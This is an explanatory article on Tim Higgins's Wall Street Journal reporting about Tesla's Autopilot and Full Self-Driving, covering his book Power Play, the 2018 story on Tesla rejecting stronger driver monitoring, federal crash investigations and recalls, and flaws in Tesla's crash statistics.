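# Tim Higgins's Wall Street Journal reporting on Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

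## Who is Tim Higgins, and how does he report on Tesla?

Tim Higgins is a business columnist at The Wall Street Journal. He joined the newspaper in 2016 to cover cars and technology, and has written about Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, ever since, first as a beat reporter and later as an author and columnist. Some of that work covers what Tesla asks of drivers while its steering software is on, and Musk's repeated promises that the software would soon need no driver. Tesla has sold such software to the public since the mid-2010s, so the reporting can be compared with crash investigations, recalls and the company's own record.

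### Driver assistance, driverless cars and the regulators

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. Two of the levels are central to Tesla's story. At Level 2, or driver assistance, software steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, or driverless operation, software drives without needing a human to take over, but only within set limits of place and conditions, such as one part of a city in fair weather. A car can drive for hours without a mistake and still be at Level 2, because it is designed for a person to catch its mistakes.

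Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both driver-assistance systems. Tesla introduced Autopilot in the mid-2010s, and drivers use it mainly on highways. FSD is a more capable paid system that also handles city streets, but despite its name, it requires supervision in customers' cars. Both systems depend on driver monitoring, the sensors and warnings that check whether the driver is paying attention.

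A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human driver, which makes it a Level 4 vehicle. Robotaxi is also the name of Tesla's ride-hailing service. A safety monitor is a company employee who rides in a robotaxi and can intervene. "Unsupervised miles" is Tesla's term for miles driven with no one in the car responsible for intervening.

Two federal agencies investigate crashes involving these systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and can order a recall, the formal remedy for a safety defect. Tesla often carries out software recalls by sending an update over the internet, so owners don't have to take their cars to a workshop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall.

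### From Detroit to the Journal

Before covering Tesla, Higgins spent almost a decade reporting on the car business from Detroit, according to the Commonwealth Club's event page *Tim Higgins*. He covered politics for the Des Moines Register and cars for the Detroit Free Press before he joined Bloomberg News in 2010, according to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists. At Bloomberg he covered Apple, worked in the Washington bureau and broke the news that General Motors would make Mary Barra the first female chief executive of a global carmaker. The Journal hired him in August 2016, and he settled in San Francisco.

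After four years covering Tesla and car technology, Higgins moved to the Apple beat. In the staff memo announcing the change, which Chris Roush reproduced in *Higgins named WSJ's Apple reporter*, the Journal's global technology editor, Jason Dean, wrote that Higgins would stay involved in Tesla coverage while the paper looked for a successor. Higgins has since become a columnist and the co-host of "Bold Names", the Journal's weekly interview podcast with business leaders, according to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Tim Higgins*. He has followed Musk's robotaxi plans in both his column and the podcast. His second book, *iWar*, is about Apple and its opponents. Harper Business published it in September 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews' *iWAR*.

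Higgins's move from beat reporter to columnist affects how to read his work. A beat reporter mainly provides new information, often from inside a company. A columnist may also break news, but can argue a view from facts that are already public.

### How he reported *Power Play*

Doubleday published Higgins's book *Power Play* on 3 August 2021, according to Penguin Random House's page for it. He had begun work on it in 2018, when Tesla seemed more likely to fail than to become one of the world's most valuable carmakers. He told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that the company was about a year behind on its Model 3 sedan and running short of cash, and that at one point more than 50 executives ranked vice president or above had left.

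Higgins interviewed hundreds of people inside and outside Tesla for his book *Power Play*, according to McElroy's programme notes for *Behind The Scenes Chaos At Tesla* (2021). EVANNEX's *New book—Power Play* (2021), a review by Charles Morris, who had written an earlier history of Tesla, adds that Higgins spoke to the co-founders JB Straubel and Martin Eberhard and to a great many former employees, many of them on condition of anonymity. He also obtained copies of emails between executives. Musk appears not to have given him an interview for the book.

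Higgins's reporting mixes several kinds of evidence, some far easier to check than others. *Power Play* (Higgins, 2021) opens with the night in March 2016 when Musk unveiled the Model 3 and told a cheering crowd that Tesla had taken more than 115,000 deposits of $1,000 each. Higgins compares the speech with the company's accounts. Tesla was using up an average of $500 million a quarter and had $1.4 billion of free cash, which put it on course to run out of money by the end of the year. Anyone can check this passage, because Musk spoke in public and Tesla, as a listed company, publishes its finances.

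A later scene is set in a glass conference room in 2004, where Musk grills Eberhard and a colleague, Ian Wright, about their plan for an electric sports car. The book prints Musk's questions as direct speech. Here the reader at least knows who was in the room, and knows from Morris that Eberhard talked to Higgins. The exact words are less certain, because the book appeared 17 years after the meeting.

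The passages on Autopilot, which are the ones that bear on safety, are even harder to check. The New Republic quotes the book's account of Sterling Anderson, who led the Autopilot programme and worried that Musk was implying the cars could drive themselves. Higgins adds that when Musk took television reporters out for rides, he demonstrated the system "with his hands off the wheel". Film of those rides would settle the claim about Musk's demonstrations, but press releases and stock-market filings are unlikely to record a manager's worries.

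Insiders are useful sources because they can show that people at a company knew of a risk, argued about it and lost, which outsiders might otherwise learn only from a lawsuit or an official inquiry. They can also fill gaps in a familiar story. In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and it was unclear for years whether the money had ever existed. Morris credits Higgins with reporting that Musk had met representatives of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund a week earlier and come away with a vague promise of support.

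Readers cannot question Higgins's unnamed sources. A former executive may have attended a meeting he describes or only heard about it from someone else. He may have left on good terms, or Musk may have fired him in front of his staff, as happened to many people in the book. Morris advises some caution with former employees' stories for this reason, though he notes that many people have described Musk's behaviour in similar terms over the years. The executives who left gave Higgins many knowledgeable sources with less reason to keep quiet, but some of them also held grudges. *Power Play* has about 20 pages of source notes, but Higgins cannot name anyone in them to whom he promised anonymity. The weekly Shepherd Express called the material from anonymous executives "unproveable" but still found the portrait of Musk plausible.

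### Musk's reply and the Tim Cook anecdote

Higgins printed Musk's response to the book in his author's note: "Most, but not all, of what you read in this book is nonsense." Higgins also wrote that Musk had received numerous chances to comment on the book's stories, facts and characterizations and had pointed to no specific inaccuracy, according to a Los Angeles Times review that Newsday reprinted. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Power Play'* (2021) says that Musk had the opportunity to review the manuscript, which goes further than the words Newsday quotes from the note. Reporters routinely ask subjects about particular claims, but few share a whole manuscript.

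Musk did dispute one episode from the book in detail, a 2016 telephone call with Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. The Los Angeles Times review revealed the story on 30 July 2021, a few days before publication. In the book's account, as described in a CNN report that WRAL TechWire carried, Cook proposed that Apple buy Tesla, and Musk agreed on the condition that "I'm CEO." Cook took a moment to realize that Musk meant chief executive of Apple, then swore and hung up.

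Musk denied it the same day. "Cook & I have never spoken or written to each other ever," he wrote on Twitter, in a post that Transport Topics' *Elon Musk Denies Talking Apple-Tesla Merger With Tim Cook* (2021) prints in full. He said he had once asked for a meeting about selling Tesla to Apple, that Cook had refused, and that nobody had proposed any conditions. Apple pointed reporters to an interview from that April in which Cook also said he had never spoken to Musk.

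Higgins replied that Musk had been offered "plenty of opportunities" to comment. He wrote that the story was "Musk's own account of the conversation" and came from people who were present when Musk told it. In *Elon*, the technology commentator Rene Ritchie collected further posts in which Higgins said that the story had circulated inside Tesla while the company struggled with its Model X, that Apple had declined several chances to comment before publication, and that Cook had said he never spoke to Musk.

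Higgins's sources could vouch that Musk told the story, but not that the call took place, because none of them is said to have been on the line. Musk and Cook both denied the call, but neither addressed what Musk may have told his staff. It is quite possible that Musk told the story and the conversation never happened, in which case both the sourcing and the denials would be accurate. According to Morris, the book attributes the anecdote to people who heard Musk's version, but much of that qualification disappeared once the story reached the headlines. Other evidence does little to settle the matter. A photograph from December 2016 shows Musk and Cook one seat apart at a meeting with Donald Trump, but nobody has established whether they talked.

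The anecdote is a poor test of the rest of the book because Higgins heard it secondhand and it concerns a private call between two people who both deny it. A dispute inside Tesla about Autopilot's design would have had more witnesses, and probably emails and engineering documents.

### What reviewers made of it

The most useful assessments of Higgins's book come from people who know Tesla independently. Russ Mitchell, who reviewed it for the Los Angeles Times, had covered the company since 2016. He found Higgins "right on the button, every time" on the facts and situations Mitchell knew, a line that Penguin Random House now uses to promote the book. Mitchell's praise is useful evidence because he worked for a competing newspaper and had his own sources, but it covers only the parts he was in a position to judge.

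Morris called the book a must-read with a wealth of new material. He also thought the Cook story dubious and the two denials unconvincing, criticised the secrecy about sources, and complained of careless editing. The book does contain at least one small inconsistency, giving the planned price of Tesla's first car as $79,999 and then as $79,900 on the same page.

The New Republic's reviewer objected that the book's central contrast, between Musk's vision and the ego that threatens to undo it, is an image Musk has long cultivated. The reviewer also argued that stories about his conduct crowd out stories about Tesla's technical problems. The reviewer was thinking of battery fires, but the point applies at least as well to driving software, where the important facts are about sensors, warnings and road conditions, and are duller to read about than Musk's conduct.

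Higgins told The Hub that Musk likes to think of himself as an engineer, but that the real value he added to Tesla was probably "his ability to sell his vision for the future" to customers and, above all, to investors. He said in the same interview that "broken promises" and exaggerations drew people into betting against the company. He also thought that the resulting drama brought Tesla attention, which sometimes helped it sell cars. The prologue of *Power Play* makes a similar argument, that belief in Musk's vision would create a market, which would bring in the cash to pay for the cars. On this view, promises about the future help finance Tesla, which gives a reporter good reason to record them and their dates.

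### Which Tesla stories are his

Higgins's book *Power Play* is mainly about batteries, factories and cash. In *Tale Of Tesla, Elon Musk Is Inherently Dramatic And Compellingly Told* (2021), a review published by WRVO, NPR's car reporter Camila Domonoske judged Higgins "quite even-handed" on Musk's decisions but noted that he paid "scant attention" to Full Self-Driving. Most of his contribution on that subject must therefore come from his journalism, where credit is harder to assign than it is for a book.

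Higgins is credited on a 2018 article about driver monitoring and on later columns and podcasts about robotaxis. Dean's memo also credits him with a string of Tesla scoops, including pieces on how Musk managed the company during the pandemic. It says that his work "with colleagues" on Musk and autonomous driving had twice in three years won awards from a society of business journalists. Dean named neither the colleagues nor the winning articles, so the memo doesn't show how much of that work was Higgins's. When Dean wrote the memo, the Journal was about to give the Tesla beat to someone else. Later Journal articles on Autopilot may well be by other reporters, and only the byline can show whether Higgins wrote one.

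## What did Higgins report about Tesla's choice of driver monitoring?

On 14 May 2018 the Journal published an article by Higgins about how Autopilot checks that its driver is paying attention. He reported that Tesla's engineers had repeatedly discussed stronger checks and that executives, including Musk, had rejected them. This section relies on outlets that quoted and summarized the article, not on the Journal's own text. Most of them credit only the newspaper, but Alex Roy names Higgins as the reporter in *Elon Musk Reportedly Rejected Driver-Monitoring for Tesla Autopilot* (2018), a commentary for the car site The Drive.

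Higgins relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*, they said some developers had worried as early as 2015, the year Autopilot went on sale, that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018) says executives considered the question before the launch and again after a fatal crash in 2016.

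The worry arises because Autopilot, a Level 2 system, can hand back control at any moment. A driver who is reading a message then has to look up, make sense of the road and steer. As the software improves, those moments become rarer and drivers find it easier to stop watching. Musk described much the same problem to analysts early that May, saying that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users and that the issue was "more one of complacency".

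The weakness was public before Higgins wrote about it. In September 2017 the NTSB called a driver's touch on the wheel a "poor surrogate" for engagement and recommended that carmakers find other ways to monitor attention, as Fortune (2017) reported. Higgins added that Tesla's engineers had discussed better sensors before Autopilot went on sale, and he reported why executives rejected them.

### Three ways to check on a driver

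Tesla chose a torque sensor, which measures twisting force on the steering wheel. A driver's hands constantly make small movements, which the software treats as a sign that someone is holding the wheel. If it detects none for a set period, it shows a warning and then sounds an alert. The sensor adds almost no cost for a carmaker because power steering already needs it.

It is also easy to fool. Roy noted that drivers had wedged fruit and water bottles into the wheel to imitate the weight of a hand. BGR's *Tesla's Autopilot Is Making Headlines Once Again For All The Wrong Reasons* (2018) mentions a $179 clamp-on device sold for the purpose. A quick touch also cleared the warnings for a while, and a driver could hold the wheel properly while looking at a phone.

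How long the software waits before warning the driver also matters. Autopilot at first let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for as long as 30 minutes, according to Green Car Reports (2018). Tesla later shortened the intervals and made the warnings more prominent. Rob Thubron wrote in *Tesla refutes reports it rejected extra autopilot safety features over costs* (2018) that, by the time of Higgins's article, a driver who ignored the warnings for a minute lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

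Tesla's engineers also discussed adding sensors to the wheel that would detect hands directly. Roy describes a capacitive version, in which a coil in the rim registers the electrical effect of a hand touching it. He wrote that the coil costs under $10, or almost nothing in a car that already has a heated steering wheel, and that a piece of fruit will not fool the sensor. But like a torque sensor, it cannot detect where the driver is looking.

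The eye-tracking system that Tesla considered combined a camera with infrared sensors. General Motors was already selling a similar one in Super Cruise, the hands-free highway system on the 2018 Cadillac CT6. In GM's system, infrared lamps in the steering wheel light the driver's face, and a small camera on the steering column films it. Software then estimates which way the head is turned and whether the eyes are open. DBusiness' *2018 Cadillac CT6 Utilizes Seeing Machines’ Technology in Super Cruise* says this works by day and night and through sunglasses. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives a series of alerts and eventually switches Super Cruise off.

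Cameras can fail too. GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable*, a note for repair technicians, explains that broken infrared lamps can bring up the message "Can't See Face Clearly". Super Cruise may then not run, which annoys the driver but is the safer way to fail. Cameras also can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

According to Consumer Reports, GM chose to monitor drivers' attention rather than rely on sensors in the wheel, and could therefore let them take their hands off it. Super Cruise reached the market two years after Autopilot, and Roy thought the extra development time showed. He found that the camera cost $261 and the wheel with its lamps cost $367 more than a standard one, or nearly $630 a car in total. Those were retail prices for spare parts, so GM presumably paid much less, although it also had to pay the software supplier.

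Green Car Reports noted that many other carmakers used torque sensors similar to Tesla's, while Cadillac and Mercedes-Benz used more advanced ones.

### Cost, effectiveness and annoyance

Higgins's sources gave several reasons for the executives' refusal. Cameras and sensors cost money. Executives doubted that eye tracking would work, partly because the camera has to find the eyes of drivers of different heights. They also feared that overly sensitive sensors would beep too often and annoy customers.

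One source told Higgins, "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it." Others said executives had made clear that there was pressure for each car to reach a certain profit margin.

Musk replied on Twitter within hours. "This is false," he wrote. "Eyetracking rejected for being ineffective, not for cost." He also complained that the Journal had left out his claim that Teslas were about four times safer than average.

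Tesla's own statement was milder. A spokesperson said that the Autopilot team based its decisions only on "what will improve safety and provide the best customer experience", and that the company had "explored many technologies" before choosing the torque sensor with visual and audio alerts. BGR observed that the spokesperson had not denied the story. That is true of the main events, but the spokesperson implicitly denied that cost was a factor.

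Tesla and Higgins's sources therefore agreed that the company had considered eye tracking and decided against it, and that doubts about its effectiveness played a part. Electrek's *Tesla chose not to add eye-tracking to Autopilot because it's ineffective* reprints a sentence from Higgins's article that lists those doubts alongside cost. Musk's "false" applies only to cost as a reason for rejecting eye tracking. He did not mention the sensors in the steering wheel, which Engadget says Tesla also rejected over cost.

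Roy argued that contact sensors plainly worked, so saving money was the only reason to leave them out. He overstates the case, because the executives' fear of annoying drivers would also explain the decision. A sensor that a water bottle cannot fool will produce more warnings for people who like to drive with their hands in their laps. Tesla's phrase about customer experience fits that explanation too.

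Nobody has published evidence that could settle how much cost mattered, such as test results for the eye tracker or the budget for the steering wheel. Higgins's source was unnamed, and Musk offered no details. Electrek, a news site that follows Tesla closely, asked Musk what had been ineffective but had received no answer when it published. Its publisher had tried Super Cruise and found the eye tracking effective but annoying.

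The source also said Musk was confident Tesla "wouldn't need it", and this may matter as much as the first half of the remark. Driver monitoring is worth less to a company that expects its cars to drive themselves soon. Roy guessed that Musk was betting on this, hoping Autopilot would develop into Full Self-Driving before he had to admit a mistake. If so, Musk's optimism about driverless cars affected the safety equipment in cars that still needed drivers.

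### Sterling Anderson

*Power Play* names Sterling Anderson, the head of Autopilot, as a dissenter. He worried that Musk was implying the cars could drive themselves, and he pushed for driver-monitoring technology. Musk refused because he did not want to add something that might nag Tesla's customers, according to Russ Mitchell's review for the Los Angeles Times, *A deep new history of Tesla takes the shine off Elon Musk* (2021). Anderson left and later co-founded Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving vehicles.

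Mitchell writes that Anderson quit "after" Musk turned him down, but not necessarily because of it. Anderson had at least one other reason to be unhappy. The Journal, though not necessarily Higgins, had earlier reported that someone asked Anderson at a meeting how Tesla could call a product "Full Self-Driving". Several employees recalled him answering, "This was Elon's decision." He resigned two months later, according to Electrek's *WSJ casts negative light on Tesla’s Autopilot ambitions*.

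In Mitchell's summary of the book, Musk objects to nagging, whereas the best-known quotation from the 2018 article is about cost. Both accounts can be right, since the article reported both reasons. The book's account makes it less likely that Tesla made the decision only to save a few dollars on each car.

### What Tesla did with its own camera

Tesla was already putting a camera inside its Model 3 when Musk called eye tracking ineffective. SlashGear's *Smarter Autopilot Attention Tracking Reportedly Vetoed By Tesla Execs* (2018) reports that Tesla had confirmed the camera, which sits above the rear-view mirror, in August 2017 but would not say what it was for. The camera was still switched off in May 2018. Musk later said it would deter passengers from vandalizing cars in Tesla's future robotaxi network.

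Tesla first used the camera in 2020, to collect pictures and video from owners who agreed to share them. It then removed some owners from its FSD test programme because they were not paying enough attention, which led people to ask why the car had not warned them at the time.

In late May 2021, Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases driver monitoring system using its cabin camera* (2021) quotes the release notes, in which Tesla told owners that the camera could now "detect and alert driver inattentiveness while Autopilot is engaged". The feature appeared first on new Model 3 and Model Y cars built without radar, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Now Uses Cabin Camera for Driver Monitoring* (2021). Drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel.

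The update came three years after Musk's tweet, and it weakens his reply without disproving it. He had said that eye tracking was ineffective when Tesla rejected it, and the technology may have improved since. But GM had been selling a camera-based system for more than three years when the update came, so Tesla was late even if its early doubts were sound.

The camera's history also complicates the explanation from Higgins's source. Tesla had already paid for the camera in the Model 3, so its price cannot explain why Tesla didn't use it for monitoring until 2021. A purpose-built eye tracker with infrared lamps would still have cost extra, as would cameras for Tesla's older models. For the Model 3, though, it seems more likely that Tesla waited because it doubted monitoring would be effective, feared annoying customers or was confident in its software.

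Having a camera did not guarantee good monitoring. Consumer Reports tested a 2022 Model S and a 2022 Model Y and found that drivers could keep using Autopilot while looking away from the road or using a phone, according to Teslarati. Autopilot and the test version of FSD also stayed on when the testers blocked the camera. These results are better evidence about Tesla's software than about cameras in general, because Tesla decides what the car does when the camera cannot see the driver.

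Tesla has since made the camera its main check. In its 2024 release notes for FSD, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, Tesla wrote that monitoring "primarily relies on the cabin camera". According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in Tesla's 2026 Model S owner's manual, a driver who repeatedly looks away sees a warning, which clears when he looks back at the road. Tesla once relied mainly on a torque sensor, but the car now asks the driver to apply a slight turning force to the wheel only when the camera cannot see his hands and arms clearly.

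If the driver ignores repeated prompts, the warnings escalate and the system shuts off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. In the newer Model 3 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the car pulls over instead. After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends FSD for a week. It removes one strikeout for every three and a half days without another.

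Some owners get around Tesla's driver monitoring. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, September 2026) described an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of owners sleeping or distracted while their Teslas drove, 17 of them from that year. Owners fooled the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner, who admitted to sleeping while the car drove, said that as the system improved "the taboo has fallen away". The videos don't show how often owners defeat the monitoring.

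Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked federal regulators whether the camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. According to Tesla's manual, monitoring stays active with sunglasses and does not need a full view of the eyes. But monitoring could stay active without detecting that a driver behind dark lenses has fallen asleep. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a prompt that encourages drivers whom the car has found to be drowsy to "stay focused with FSD", a system that depends on the driver being alert.

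Tesla tells owners not to rely on the monitoring. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, it warns that the system may alert attentive drivers and fail to alert inattentive ones, and that it is not safe to stop watching the road just because no warning has appeared.

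## Did crash investigations and recalls bear the reporting out?

Federal investigators have largely confirmed the worry that Higgins attributed to Tesla's engineers, that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers watching the road. They have also found faults largely unrelated to attention, such as cars that lose traction on wet roads and software that fails to detect when glare has blinded its cameras. They did not examine why executives turned down better sensors, so the dispute over cost remains as unresolved as it was in 2018.

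### The death of Joshua Brown

Joshua Brown, an Ohio man who had posted videos praising Autopilot, died near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned left across the highway in front of his Model S, which drove under the trailer at 74 mph with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Brown used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Investigators found no sign that he braked or steered before the impact.

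NHTSA looked for a failure peculiar to the car, such as a faulty part, according to Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors*. On a test track, the Tesla's automatic brakes prevented most rear-end collisions but did not respond effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA also tested a Mercedes, which did no better, and carmakers said they had not designed their brakes for crossing traffic. NHTSA concluded that there was no defect.

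The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him ignore the road for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The two agencies' findings are compatible, since a system can work as its makers intended and still encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

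The NTSB also objected to where Brown could use Autopilot. Tesla's manual recommended it only for highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. A better steering-wheel sensor for monitoring drivers would not have solved this problem. In March 2019, ten months after Higgins's article, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB again cited overreliance and a design that permitted inattention, and this time it also faulted Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

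### The 2021 investigation and the recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, with 15 injuries and one death. Most of the cars gave a collision alert just before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash, so a driver who looked up only then had almost no time to react.

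NHTSA then widened the investigation to ask whether Autopilot itself weakened drivers' supervision. The agency began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, writing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

Tesla's remedy was a software update that changed the warnings and added checks for drivers who used Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose the use of Autosteer. By January 2026 the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

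### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. It excluded 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes | Link to the 2018 concern about inattention |
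|---|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 | Direct |
| The driver turned off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | Partial, because drivers were also confused about what was still on |
| The car left a wet or slippery road | 145 | Weaker, because the main problem was using Autopilot in unsuitable conditions |

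Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA also counted 49 injuries in this group, but only from crashes up to August 2022, so the true number is probably higher.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) offers the strongest support for the engineers' worry. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 frontal crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it would have been visible for more than ten. A car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on drivers' reactions, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

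Tesla's monitoring had classed these drivers as sufficiently engaged at the time, which is the failure one would expect from a torque sensor. The pattern appeared in every version of Tesla's hardware. One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, involved a 2023 Model Y, built well after Tesla had started using its cabin camera to check on drivers.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with software that had few limits on its use. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

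The agency did not estimate how many of the crashes an eye tracker or a touch-sensitive wheel would have prevented, so its findings support the engineers' diagnosis more strongly than any of the remedies they proposed.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with reported injuries, and says the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by December 2026.

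### The Journal's crash analysis

In July 2024 the Journal published its own investigation of Autopilot crashes. The description of the Journal's podcast about the project, *Hidden Autopilot Data Shows Patterns in Tesla Crashes* (2024), names senior video journalist Frank Matt as the guest who explains the analysis. It doesn't mention Higgins, and without a byline there is no basis for crediting him with the work.

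Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance, but Tesla has kept much of its data from the public by calling it proprietary. The Journal collected crash reports from individual states and matched them to Tesla's federal filings. According to a transcript of the Journal's video on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, the reporters reconstructed 222 of more than 1,000 crashes. In 44 of those 222, a Tesla on Autopilot veered suddenly, and in 31 it failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. The failures to stop caused the most serious injuries and deaths.

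To learn what the software had detected, which a police report can't show, the reporters also obtained computers from salvaged Teslas and had hackers extract the data, Notebookcheck reported. In one 2021 crash near Los Angeles, one of the car's cameras detected a wrecked pickup truck in the road but another did not, and the Tesla hit it at full speed. John Bernal, a former Tesla employee who had labelled images to train the software, told the Journal that poorly calibrated cameras could place the same truck in positions several feet apart. Tesla had fired him in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot's failures.

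The Journal concluded that Tesla's heavy reliance on cameras was putting the public at risk. Many other companies also use radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and some use lidar, which uses laser pulses. These sensors can detect a solid object without recognizing what it is. Camera software learns from examples and can fail to recognize something unfamiliar. Steven Hendrickson died in Fontana, California, in May 2021 when his Model 3 struck an overturned truck at night. An expert who reviewed the video for the Journal suggested that Tesla had not trained the system on pictures of overturned double trailers.

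Tesla replied that Hendrickson's car had warned him 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun braking before impact. The warnings are evidence against Hendrickson, but they also fit the 2018 concern, because Autopilot was still running after the last warning.

The 222 cases include only crashes for which reporters could find matching records, so their proportions may not hold for the rest. Some of the sudden swerves may have had causes that NHTSA identified, such as slippery roads or drivers accidentally nudging the wheel. The Journal's figures also don't compare Teslas with similar cars that have lidar. Individual crashes can show that the cameras failed, but without that comparison they can't show how many lives other sensors would have saved.

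Extra sensors help only if the software acts on what they detect. Brown's 2015 Model S had radar as well as a camera, but when the camera could not classify an object, the automatic brakes would respond only if both sensors detected it. The NTSB found no sign that the car had detected the truck.

### Poor visibility and traffic violations

NHTSA began a narrower investigation of Tesla's cameras on 17 October 2024. It concerns the part of FSD that should detect when glare, fog or dust has reduced visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA had counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the investigation in March 2026. The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that this step typically comes before a recall.

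Tesla has updated the detection software. Tesla's own analysis found that the new version might have affected three of the incidents, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA was still gathering evidence on 2 July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

This investigation gives some support to the Journal's concern about cameras, although NHTSA is examining whether FSD warns drivers in time, not whether Tesla should add lidar. The fault also differs from the 2018 problem Higgins reported, which was that the car could not detect when its driver had stopped watching. Here, the car may fail to detect that its cameras' view is impaired. The two faults are worse together, because an inattentive driver most needs an early warning.

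In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how FSD itself drives. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that it covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, with more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. The errors began with the software, though an attentive driver might have prevented some of the incidents.

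### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main defence is that drivers crash less often with its software than without it. After Brown's death, the company said his was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, compared with a US average of one death every 94 million miles.

A single death is very weak evidence of the underlying rate. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given average. If Autopilot's true rate were 5.57 deaths per 130 million miles, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one death or none, and if it were 0.025, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. These rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5.1 billion. Tesla's evidence was therefore compatible with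 Autopilot being anywhere from four times as deadly as the average to more than 50 times safer.

More miles narrow that range but do not make the comparison fair. In 2018, Musk claimed that Teslas were about four times ("4X") safer than average, but he was comparing fairly new, expensive cars with all vehicles on American roads. New cars have better brakes and crash protection than old ones, and people who can afford expensive cars are less likely to be teenagers.

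The type of road also distorts Autopilot's figures. Suppose a driver has one crash every four million miles on highways and one every million miles in town, whether or not Autopilot is on. If he always uses it on highways and drives by hand in town, Autopilot will appear four times safer even though it prevents no crashes. Drivers also tend to take over when conditions become difficult, which leaves Autopilot with the easier miles.

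Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, one per 1.40 million in Teslas without it, and a US average of one per 652,000. Teslas appeared more than twice as safe as average even without Autopilot, so something else accounts for a good part of the gap between Teslas on Autopilot and the US average. Comparing Teslas only with each other removes much of the difference in the cars, but not the difference in roads.

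The way Tesla counts crashes may explain some of Autopilot's apparent advantage. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tightener. Airbags go off in 18% of the crashes that police record. If the US average covers all police-reported crashes, counting only those with airbags would change it to about one crash per 3.6 million miles. Cars using Autopilot would then travel about a third farther between crashes than the average, rather than more than seven times as far. This is a rough calculation, since seat-belt tighteners can fire when airbags don't. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's cars had never reported to the company.

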